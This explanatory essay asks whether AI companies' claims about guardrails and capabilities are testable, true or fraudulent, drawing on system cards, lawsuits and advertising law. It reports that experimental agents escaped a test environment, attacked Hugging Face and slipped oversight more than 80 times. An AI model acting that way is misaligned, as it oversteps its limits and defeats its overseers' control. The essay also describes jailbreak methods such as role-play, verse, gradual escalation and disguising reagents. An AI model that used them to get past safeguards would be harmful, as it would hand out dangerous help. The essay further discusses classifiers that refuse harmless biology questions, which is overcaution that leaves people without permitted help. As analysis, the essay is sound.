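# Is AI a Scam? Whether Claims About AI Guardrails and Capabilities Can Be Tested, and Whether They Are True

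## Guardrails and the claims companies make for them

A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text of its own and, increasingly, to write software and operate other programs. OpenAI sells access to such models through ChatGPT, and Anthropic through Claude. The text they learn from includes a good deal about malware, poisons and other things that a developer would rather not hand out. A guardrail is any measure by which the developer tries to stop an AI system from producing or doing something the developer has ruled out. (The companies themselves mostly write "safeguard".)

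AI companies make public claims about their guardrails and their models' abilities, and customers, investors and governments act on those claims. Some critics call the business a scam. They say the companies sell safety and capability on promises nobody can check, and they compare the trade to pyramid schemes and perpetual motion machines. Judging that accusation requires some knowledge of how guardrails work, because the word "guardrail" covers at least seven different things, and a claim that is sensible about one can be absurd about another.

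### Seven layers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent.

The first guardrail is applied when the developer filters the training text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its GPT-5.6 models, describes filters that reduce personal information and harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. A filter could also remove recipes for chemical weapons, and a model trained without the recipes will have more trouble producing them. But no filter can remove the general chemistry from which a capable model might work out a recipe, because the developer wants the same model to help with chemistry homework. Filtering evidently leaves considerable risk, since OpenAI still treated GPT-5.6 as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk and built further safeguards on that assumption.

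Next, the developer trains the model to refuse. Trainers show it example requests and adjust it until it declines the forbidden ones and answers the rest. After this, the model usually refuses the plain question about nerve agents. But training only produces a tendency to refuse, and a user who rewords the question may get past it. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), listed some ways to do this. A user can wrap the request in a role-play, write it as verse, or begin with innocent questions and escalate gradually. Vassilev attributes the weakness to the fact that there is always another way to say the same thing. When Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written attack prompts on a 2024 version of Claude with no outside protection, the model blocked 14% of them.

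Developers also put classifiers around the model, which are smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and forbidden. OpenAI runs two in sequence on GPT-5.6. A fast one checks whether a conversation touches on a dangerous subject. If it does, a slower one identifies what kind of threat the answer would contribute to and blocks the answer if the risk is high. On the larger GPT-5.6 models, another classifier reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. It can pause an answer partway through while a second check decides whether to let it finish.

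Anthropic found weaknesses in such screens by attacking its own. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version examined questions and answers separately. Attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless when read alone. Others scattered a forbidden question through computer code and had the model reassemble it. A newer classifier that reads the question and answer together cut successful attacks by more than half but did not eliminate them. It also needed 50% more computing, which Anthropic reduced by first screening exchanges with a compute-light probe of the model's activations.

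The fourth layer consists of written instructions. A developer, or a business that builds a product on the model, places a "system message" before the user's text. OpenAI uses it to tell GPT-5.6 when to ask for confirmation before a risky action on a computer, and can revise that policy quickly. A school's chemistry tutor might be instructed to keep to the syllabus, so it would turn away the nerve-agent question along with questions about football. But the model receives both the instruction and the user's attempt to cancel it as text. Developers train models to rank the system message above the user, and models have become good at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness on the company's own tests of this ranking, but the ranking is learned behavior and can still fail.

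Limits on tools come closer to being a lock. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that disables some features and confines web browsing to stored copies of pages. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so clever wording can't override them. The setting is meant to counter prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or file and hopes the model will follow them, for instance by sending out private data. The protection is partial. The setting restricts the route by which data would leave, but OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answer. The setting does nothing against the nerve-agent question, because the harm there is in the answer itself.

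Limits on who may use a model matter more for that question. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in two forms that June: Claude Fable 5, with strong guardrails, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer guardrails, for a small number of trusted partners in cyberdefence. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable model. An access limit does not help if a trusted user has bad intentions or if someone steals that user's password. OpenAI monitors even the people it has vetted, and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help for them.

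The last layer is account monitoring. Someone who never asks about nerve agents outright, but asks twenty innocent-looking chemistry questions over a month, may pass every check on single messages and still leave a pattern. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds, mostly by machine and sometimes by hand, and can restrict or ban them. But the user may already have the answers by the time a reviewer notices the pattern, and a banned user can try to open another account. OpenAI also calls this monitoring a coarse tool and expects it to flag some legitimate security work.

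Engineers call stacking these layers defence in depth, and its advantage is that an attacker has to get through all of them. If two layers each missed one attack in ten, and missed them independently, only one attack in a hundred would get through both. But it is doubtful that the layers are independent. A disguise that fools the model may well fool a classifier that learned from similar examples, so OpenAI trains the two separately. The company also reasons that a would-be poisoner needs repeated help over many steps, so a single lapse does limited damage. That may be right, but it is an assumption about attackers, and it fails if someone finds a method that works every time.

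### Jailbreaks, red teams and false refusals

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent. Some jailbreaks are trivial because they extract only one answer, which the developer would have preferred to withhold but which anyone could find elsewhere. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that defeats a model's guardrails across a whole range of forbidden requests. Companies fear this kind most because the attacker doesn't have to start over with each question.

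AI companies differ on how wide a range of forbidden questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. In a contest that Anthropic ran before February 2025, a jailbreak counted only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's first-pass test was forbidden output on "multiple examples". A company's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is therefore stronger under OpenAI's definition than under the rules of Anthropic's contest.

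Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. OpenAI engaged four private red-teaming organisations for GPT-5.6 and let them see the classifiers' results in real time, which a real attacker could not do. It also uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that improves by practising against other models. Finding a flaw proves that it exists, but a failed search is weaker evidence that the system is secure, and its strength depends on the red team's skill, access and time.

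Guardrails also block harmless requests, an error called a false refusal, and companies accept some of these on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls the "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that an August update reduced diversions to a weaker model by about 85%. Harmless and dangerous biology questions can be hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a question about that work could look alarming to a classifier. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the launch, calls the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but grants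 that Anthropic was consistent in using them. A figure for how much a guardrail blocks means little without a figure for false refusals, since a system that refused everything would stop every attack.

### Five kinds of claim

Company statements about guardrails and models come in five kinds, and each needs different evidence.

Some company claims are absolute, meaning they allow no exceptions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the 21 October announcement of a web browser with ChatGPT built in, said that the browser's agent "cannot run code in the browser, download files, or install extensions". (OpenAI has since deprecated Atlas.) "Cannot" may be literally true there because the claim is about tool limits. The same wording is harder to justify for guardrails that a model or classifier has learned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, described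 safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

On 1 September 2026, two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "Astra refuses 91.5% of requests". That is the share it refused in a test set of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, of which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The test set is not a sample of what users ask, and a determined attacker can try other requests.

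A block rate depends on which attacks are counted. Anthropic's statement that its first classifiers "blocked 95% of attacks" is based on a fall in the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Since 4.4 is about 5% of 86, the 95% counts only attacks that would have beaten the unprotected model. Anthropic's later figure of "over 99%", from 30 June 2026, is narrower still because it covers only one technique, which Amazon researchers had reported and a new classifier then targeted.

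When a company describes its testing process, readers learn how hard it tried. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI said that it had used "over 700,000 A100e GPU hours" to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A GPU hour is an hour's work by one of the processors that run AI. This was a large search, but the figure doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain to be found. OpenAI reported in the same document that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with privileged access to the guardrails, had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours.

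Promises concern what the company will do later, and some commit it to much more than others. Anthropic wrote on 30 June 2026 that for the most severe jailbreaks "we will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations". This names a trigger and an action, so outsiders could in principle tell if the company broke its promise, although Anthropic itself confirms whether a jailbreak is severe enough to trigger it. OpenAI closed its September post on Astra with "We will take the time and do the work needed", which is so general that it is hard to say what would break it.

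The fifth kind is the capability claim, that a system can do some task. In the same post OpenAI said of Astra that, with the right tools and access, "it can find previously unknown security flaws". As an example, OpenAI cited two such flaws that the model discovered and used during a test. One success shows that a model can do a task, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds or at what cost, which a buyer would also want to know.

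Plenty of company prose is looser than any of these. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra has the model "significantly more robust than its predecessors", which amounts to a comparison of rates without the rates. (Some of the numbers are in the system card.)

### The four charges

Critics bring four charges against such claims, and often run them together.

One view is that the claims cannot be tested. Vassilev makes the starkest argument for it, which is that current models accept prompts as long as a library shelf of text and there are "not enough resources on Earth" to try every possible prompt. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of his work, he still recommended constant red-teaming and repair. His argument therefore weakens claims that a guardrail always works much more than claims about how often it fails.

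Another charge is that the claims are false. Max Horder (2026), in *I don't trust AI's built-in 'safety systems'*, said of the guardrails companies promise, "Sometimes it comes out that they're lying, and no such guardrails exist". Taken literally, the claim that no such guardrails exist is weak, because Horder cites no case and users whose biology questions Fable 5 refused had encountered a guardrail. In June 2026 a researcher made a more specific claim, that Fable 5's guardrails had already been bypassed. Eduard Kovacs reported for *SecurityWeek* that Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

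The first half of Horder's sentence, "they're lying", accuses the speakers of not believing what they say. That charge needs evidence about what people inside a company knew or thought. A failed guardrail does not provide that evidence, because an engineer can sincerely believe a guardrail works and be wrong.

The remaining charge is that the claims deceive the people who rely on them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made this charge in court on 16 November 2026, four months after experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing and close monitoring "were misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". The allegations mainly concern the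 guardrails around OpenAI's internal experiments. Bonta says that in these experiments the company deliberately removes protections that it builds into its public models.

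## What makes a claim a scam: fraud, puffery and honest error

Bonta called OpenAI's assurances "misleading", which is a milder accusation than "scam". "Scam" has no fixed legal meaning, and the closest legal term is fraud. Someone who alleges fraud in a US court generally has to prove that the speaker made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or was reckless (didn't care whether it was true), and wanted the victim to act on it. They must also prove that the statement was material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable person deciding what to do, and that the victim relied on it and lost something as a result.

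Suppose a company sells a hospital a chatbot with the line "our guardrail blocks 99% of attacks". The guardrail actually blocks 60%, and an attacker talks the chatbot into handing over patient records. Whether this is fraud depends on what the company knew when it made the claim. If the engineers had measured 60%, the marketing department wrote 99% anyway, and the hospital bought the product because of that figure, it is fraud. If nobody had measured anything and someone made the number up, it is probably fraud too, because inventing a figure is highly reckless. If the engineers ran a decent test and got 99%, and the attacker then came up with a trick nobody had thought of, the claim was an honest error rather than fraud. The hospital has still lost just as much, and may be able to sue for negligence or breach of contract.

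Companies can more easily make honest errors about guardrails than about most products, because attackers keep inventing new methods. A guardrail that blocked 99% of attacks in a March test may block fewer by June, and a company that doesn't yet know this is making an honest error if it still advertises 99%. Once the company learns that a new attack works, it can't go on advertising that figure in good faith.

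### Deception, puffery and bubbles

Deceptive advertising requires much less proof than fraud. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on 1 June, follows the state's supreme court in defining deception as a representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. This definition doesn't depend on the speaker's state of mind, so the 99% advertisement could be deceptive in all three versions of the hospital story. Under the Florida statute, state of mind matters mainly for punishment, because a business that "knew or should have known" its conduct was deceptive can owe up to $10,000 per violation.

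Because that definition includes omissions, an AI company's advertisement could be deceptive even if its figures are accurate. This could happen if the hospital's vendor did block 99% of attacks of one kind but left out that it had tried only that kind.

Puffery is vague praise that the law doesn't treat as a statement of fact, on the theory that no reasonable buyer relies on it. "The safest chatbot in healthcare" would probably count, at least if the vendor attached no safety score to it. Real statements often mix puffery with factual claims. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. "Industry-leading" is puffery, but anyone could compare products to check whether many others lack these protections.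 The statement also mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and anyone could check whether those exist.

Some claims are hard to classify as either puffery or statements of fact. Florida objects in its complaint to the promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". "In your pocket" is clearly figurative, but "Ph.D. level" sounds like something an exam could measure, and a court could reasonably treat the claim as either.

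The puffery rule has the awkward side effect of encouraging vague claims. OpenAI took more legal risk when it wrote that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test set than when it called the model "significantly more robust". Critics who complain that AI claims can't be checked should want more specific claims like the first, even though these can turn out to be false.

In a speculative bubble, the price of an asset climbs far above what its earnings could justify because buyers expect to sell to someone else for more. A bubble differs from a pyramid scheme, which pays earlier members with later members' money, and it can form without anyone making a false statement. Investors could pay far too much for the hospital's chatbot vendor even if its guardrail did block 99% of attacks. A crash in AI shares would therefore be evidence that investors had been too optimistic, but very little evidence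 that anyone had lied about a guardrail.

### Evidence before the claim

American advertising law also requires a seller to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim, including one about AI, before making it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) shows how the rule works. The commission (FTC) polices advertising in the US. Workado sold a tool for telling human writing from machine writing, and advertised it as over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In testing, it was around 53% accurate on non-academic text written by AI. Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, said in the agency's announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". According to the FTC, the developers had trained or tuned the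 underlying model to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting text such as marketing copy.

The FTC charged that Workado's 98% claim was false, misleading, or unsubstantiated when the company made it. On the last charge, Workado would have broken the rule even if the 98% figure had turned out to be right, because sellers need evidence for a claim when they make it.

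This puts the burden of gathering evidence on the seller, for good reason. The seller can find out what text the model learned from, which a customer pasting in a blog post can't do. The seller can also run one test of a few thousand documents, which is far cheaper than every customer running their own. Without the rule, a regulator would have to disprove each claim from outside, and a company could gain by never testing its product, because there would be no bad results to find.

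The rule also applies to claims that can't be tested. If critics are right that nobody can check whether a certain guardrail works, then the company can't have checked it either, and it has no grounds for stating as a fact that it works. The company could still truthfully say that it had run certain tests and got certain results.

The final order, which the FTC approved on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". The proposed version, published that May, called for evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness would matter a great deal for guardrails, because a test on one version of a model may not describe the version on sale three months later. The proposal also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within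 a day of making a claim. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

It is less clear how much evidence is enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), describes the standards for AI performance claims as still in development and expects them to cover how a company trained and tested its model. Claims about guardrails would be harder to test than Workado's claims about its detector. A fixed sample of blog posts gives a fair estimate of a detector's accuracy because the posts don't change in response to the detector. Attackers do adapt to guardrails, so a company could pass an easy test and report the result accurately without showing that its guardrails would stop an attacker who adapts.

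A Texas case from the previous year shows how much evidence is needed to support a claim of a very small error rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that drafts summaries of patients' records. Such systems sometimes "hallucinate", or state things that are wrong or made up. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised separate rates for "critical" and "severe" hallucinations. It put the first below 0.001% and the second below one in 100,000, which is the same number. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced an agreement on 18 September 2024 to resolve the state's allegations.

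Texas called the rates "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reported, but gave no measured rate of its own. So this case is much weaker evidence of a false claim than Workado's, where the claimed accuracy was 98 percent and the measured accuracy was 53 percent.

To be 95% confident that its true rate of severe errors was below one in 100,000, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries in a row without one. If severe errors occur independently at that rate, the chance of finding none in n summaries is about e^(−n/100,000), which for n = 300,000 is e^(−3), or roughly 5%. Someone competent would have to check each summary, which at five minutes apiece would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough material, and it may have had a faster way of checking. But establishing a rate this low takes far more work than advertising it. The same arithmetic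 applies to any company that says its guardrail almost never fails.

The settlement required Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces admitted nothing and told the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its rate accurately. It also complained that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, which runs for five years and was not a financial settlement.

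### AI washing

AI washing means overstating how much AI a product uses or how well that AI works. According to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, brought the first enforcement actions over it. The SEC (2024) announced on 18 March that two investment advisers would pay: Delphia $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.

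Delphia told clients from 2019 to 2023 that it fed their data to an artificial intelligence that could predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia didn't have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it claimed. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The dispute was over whether the advertised capability existed at all, so there are no percentages to compare. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

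OpenAI and Anthropic do have AI, so critics of guardrails aren't accusing them of this plain sort of AI washing. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) lists several other sorts, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good they are for the environment. Two fit safety claims better. A company can leave out known failures, or it can promote "Responsible AI" without any controls to back it up. Elsayed calls the second ethics washing or trustwashing, and gives the example of a firm that makes an ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits.

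Elsayed writes that AI washing is growing significantly, but the paper is conceptual and includes no count of cases. Its example of trustwashing doesn't describe the leading labs very well, since they publish detailed policies and hire outside testers. California accuses OpenAI of not following its own internal policies. That would be a different failing, and arguably a worse one, because a company with a written policy can hardly say it hadn't thought about the problem.

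### The suits over safety claims

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, and its complaint alleges fraud as well as deceptive practices. This makes it a good example of applying the elements of fraud to a real safety statement, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which OpenAI posted on LinkedIn.

Florida's attorney general argues that safety is material to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT, that OpenAI advertised it to attract users, that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers, and that Floridians' reliance on the assurance led to minors being harmed. These allegations cover most of the elements of fraud, but they have two weak points. The first is the word "helps" in OpenAI's slogan. A seat belt helps keep drivers safe even though some belted drivers die, and evidence that ChatGPT has harmed teenagers doesn't by itself contradict the claim that its protections help. Florida would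 presumably answer that a parent who reads the slogan will believe the product is safe. That is a sensible reading of an advertisement, but it supports the deception count better than the fraud count.

The second weak point is knowledge. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes carelessness, which is less than the knowledge or recklessness that fraud normally requires. Florida also alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had voiced, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. If Florida can prove that, it might amount to recklessness. Florida makes these allegations on "information and belief", which means it believes them but doesn't know them first-hand. It asserts personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements.

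Eight more states filed separate suits under consumer protection laws on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans" (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The allegation closest to guardrails is that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

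The word "adequate" is hard to litigate, because whether OpenAI's tests were adequate depends on what one thinks they should catch. If OpenAI had instead said that it ran a test it hadn't run, the statement would be plainly false. The plaintiffs also make large claims. Idaho's suit describes "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" as one of the harms of OpenAI's conduct, and Idaho would struggle to substantiate that to the standard the FTC applied to Workado.

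According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT operates. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children. These include safeguards meant to reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content, and a rule that users under 18 need a parent's permission. It also said that "no system can be perfect", and that it wanted policies for the whole industry rather than for one company. Fortune noted that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. An improved product affects what a judge might order now, but it doesn't make earlier advertising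 true. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the version's protections don't work as intended.

California's suit concerns different promises, those OpenAI made about its own laboratory. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite its assurances of constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the July attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, and that it has resisted subpoenas for the details.

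OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI's work since July includes publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's conduct after the attack, but it doesn't address whether the earlier assurances were true.

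California brings its case under the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. Neither law requires the state to prove the traditional elements of fraud.

All nine of these autumn suits are new, and a complaint gives only one side's account. The suits may also end without a ruling on who was right. In August 2026, Meta settled nearly every state's claims over children's safety for $18 billion, ending a trial. If OpenAI also settled, the public would learn the settlement amount but might not learn whether the allegations were true.

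### False statements about catastrophe, and statements to investors

California also has a law specifically about what AI companies say about safety. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which are their rules for handling catastrophic risks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers may not make misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, or materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law allows for honest error by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. These provisions would not cover a false claim about guardrails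 against homework cheating.

Within weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with that rating, and said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

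The dispute exposes a weakness in the law. OpenAI wrote the promise, but if the promise is ambiguous, it is harder to show that OpenAI broke it or made false statements about keeping it. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A company going public in the United States must file a registration statement that describes its business and main risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company over a material false statement or misleading omission in that document without proving that the company knew the document was false or misleading. The claim "our safeguards prevent misuse" would therefore carry more legal risk for the company there than in a blog post. By 2024, the SEC was warning public companies to watch for misstatements about AI that could be material to investors.

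### How much of a fraud case the record supports

There is some patchy evidence that guardrail claims meet the first part of the definition of fraud, a false statement of material fact. Companies have made factual statements, and safety is plainly material to a parent or a hospital, but it is harder to show that the statements are false. Published rates such as Astra's 91.5% are narrow enough that they may well be accurate, and critics usually complain that readers will take them to mean more than they do. Absolute claims about guardrails that a model has learned are easier to disprove, because a single jailbreak can contradict them. California's allegation about OpenAI's laboratory is probably the best candidate for a false safety statement, since constant oversight is hard to reconcile with learning of an attack from the victim, though much will depend on exactly what OpenAI promised.

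Reliance and loss are easier to find among ChatGPT's ordinary users than among the people whom guardrails against hackers and poisoners are supposed to protect. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT because of a safety slogan relied on that slogan, and Florida will have to show that such parents exist and that their reliance led to the harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have hurt it just as much if it had never read OpenAI's statements about secure testing. People harmed by a failed guardrail often never bought anything from the company, which is one reason nuisance law may suit such cases better than fraud.

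The case for fraud is weakest on whether the company knew its claims were false. The evidence in these complaints is mostly about haste, motive and general awareness of danger. Florida cites press reports about former employees and an open letter in which some of them warned that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". This is evidence of a motive to mislead, but many honest companies have the same motive. California points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but a company can know that a danger exists and still sincerely, even foolishly, believe it is under control.

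OpenAI's own disclosures also count against the idea that it hid the weakness of its guardrails. OpenAI itself reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks. A frank system card doesn't excuse a misleading advertisement, since few parents read system cards, but it makes an intent to conceal less likely. An internal test result that predated an advertisement and contradicted a figure in it would be much better evidence of fraud than anything described here. California's subpoenas could uncover such a result, if one exists.

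## The comparison with pyramid schemes

The lawsuits are about what AI companies told the public, but critics who compare AI to a pyramid scheme are mostly talking about who puts money in, who takes it out, and whether the business would survive without new investors. They use "pyramid scheme" and "Ponzi scheme" loosely, and some of what they describe is closer to what the economist Hyman Minsky called Ponzi finance.

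### Three arrangements with similar names

In a pyramid scheme, members pay to join and earn money by recruiting more members, rather than by selling something to people who want to use it. Suppose joining costs $100 and a member gets $50 for each person she recruits. She needs two recruits to break even and three to make a profit. If everybody recruits three, the twenty-first round needs more than 10 billion people, which is more than the world's population. Whenever the scheme stops, about two thirds of the members are in the last round and have recruited nobody.

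Investors in a Ponzi scheme don't have to recruit anyone. A promoter takes $100 each from ten people, promises them 20% a month from a trading strategy, and does no trading. At the end of the month he owes them $200 in "profit", so he takes $100 each from two new investors and uses it to pay the first ten. The next month he owes $240. The scheme depends on a lie about where the profits come from, because hardly anyone would invest if they knew.

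Ponzi finance doesn't require deception. Minsky sorted borrowers by whether their income covers their debts. Some can pay the interest and repay the loan, while others can pay only the interest and have to keep renewing the loan. A Ponzi borrower can't even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling something. For example, someone who borrows $1,000 at 10% to buy a garage that brings in $60 a year in rent owes $100 in interest, so she borrows another $40. The lender may know this and still agree to the loan because they both expect the garage to be worth $1,500 soon. If they are wrong, they lose money, even though neither deceived the other.

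### Recruits and workers

In *LLM as MLM*, Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, bases her comparison on the similar abbreviations for large language models and multi-level marketing companies, which pay sellers partly for the sales of people they recruit. She quotes Bridget Read's account of a Ponzi scheme as an "endless chain" that always needs new people and eventually runs out of them. She then lists the AI industry's own demands: "Endless expansion. Endless power. Endless computation."

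AI resembles a pyramid scheme only in needing more and more to keep going, and it doesn't meet the definition of one. The chain in Read's account breaks because early investors are paid with later investors' money, which is a different problem from needing ever more electricity. A ChatGPT subscriber pays a monthly fee for a chatbot and doesn't earn a living by signing up friends.

Watters has a better point about products. She writes that almost all the software companies now sell to schools as "AI" is the same software they used to sell as "personalized learning" or "adaptive learning". If so, that is AI washing, and a school could investigate by asking the vendor what changed. But she gives no count, and she is accusing education companies rather than model developers.

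She also defends the word "con", which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna use in their book *The AI Con* to mean "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". That is a much looser standard than fraud, and plenty of ordinary advertising would meet it.

Adio Dinika, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Guardian in September 2025 that AI is a pyramid scheme of human labour. He was talking about the people who rate and correct AI systems' answers. In this pyramid, a few rich companies sit above many contract workers whose judgments go into the models. Unlike recruits to a pyramid scheme, these workers earn wages, don't pay to join, and don't depend on recruiting others for their income. Dinika's complaint is about who does the work and who gets the money and credit, and it could be justified even if every AI product worked as advertised.

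The labour complaint is somewhat relevant to guardrails, because developers use human judgments to teach models which requests to refuse. Hurried or badly paid raters would presumably make worse judgments.

### Money that has to keep coming

The financing version of the comparison is more serious. Ed Zitron, a technology journalist, made it in an August 2026 podcast interview that Shortform's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026) summarises. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic sell their services at a loss, cover the gap with cash from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and then spend much of that cash on those same companies' computers. In his view, what looks like demand for AI is therefore largely the tech giants' own money returning to them. He also says that the gap keeps growing and that OpenAI expects to need $100 billion a year, and he predicts that the company will run out of money by 2027.

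OpenAI's results support a good part of this. *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly triple the figure a year earlier. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. That was down from $2.50 the quarter before, but the loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese finance site 金融界.

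A company in that position needs new money to keep going, but this doesn't make it a Ponzi scheme. OpenAI spends its investors' money on computers and staff rather than paying it to earlier investors as fake profit. It also tells investors that it is losing billions, whereas a Ponzi promoter has to hide losses. What Minsky called Ponzi finance is a closer match, because OpenAI's income doesn't cover its bills. But his category is about debt, and shareholders can't demand interest. To the extent that OpenAI sells shares, its investors may lose everything without the company ever missing a payment to them.

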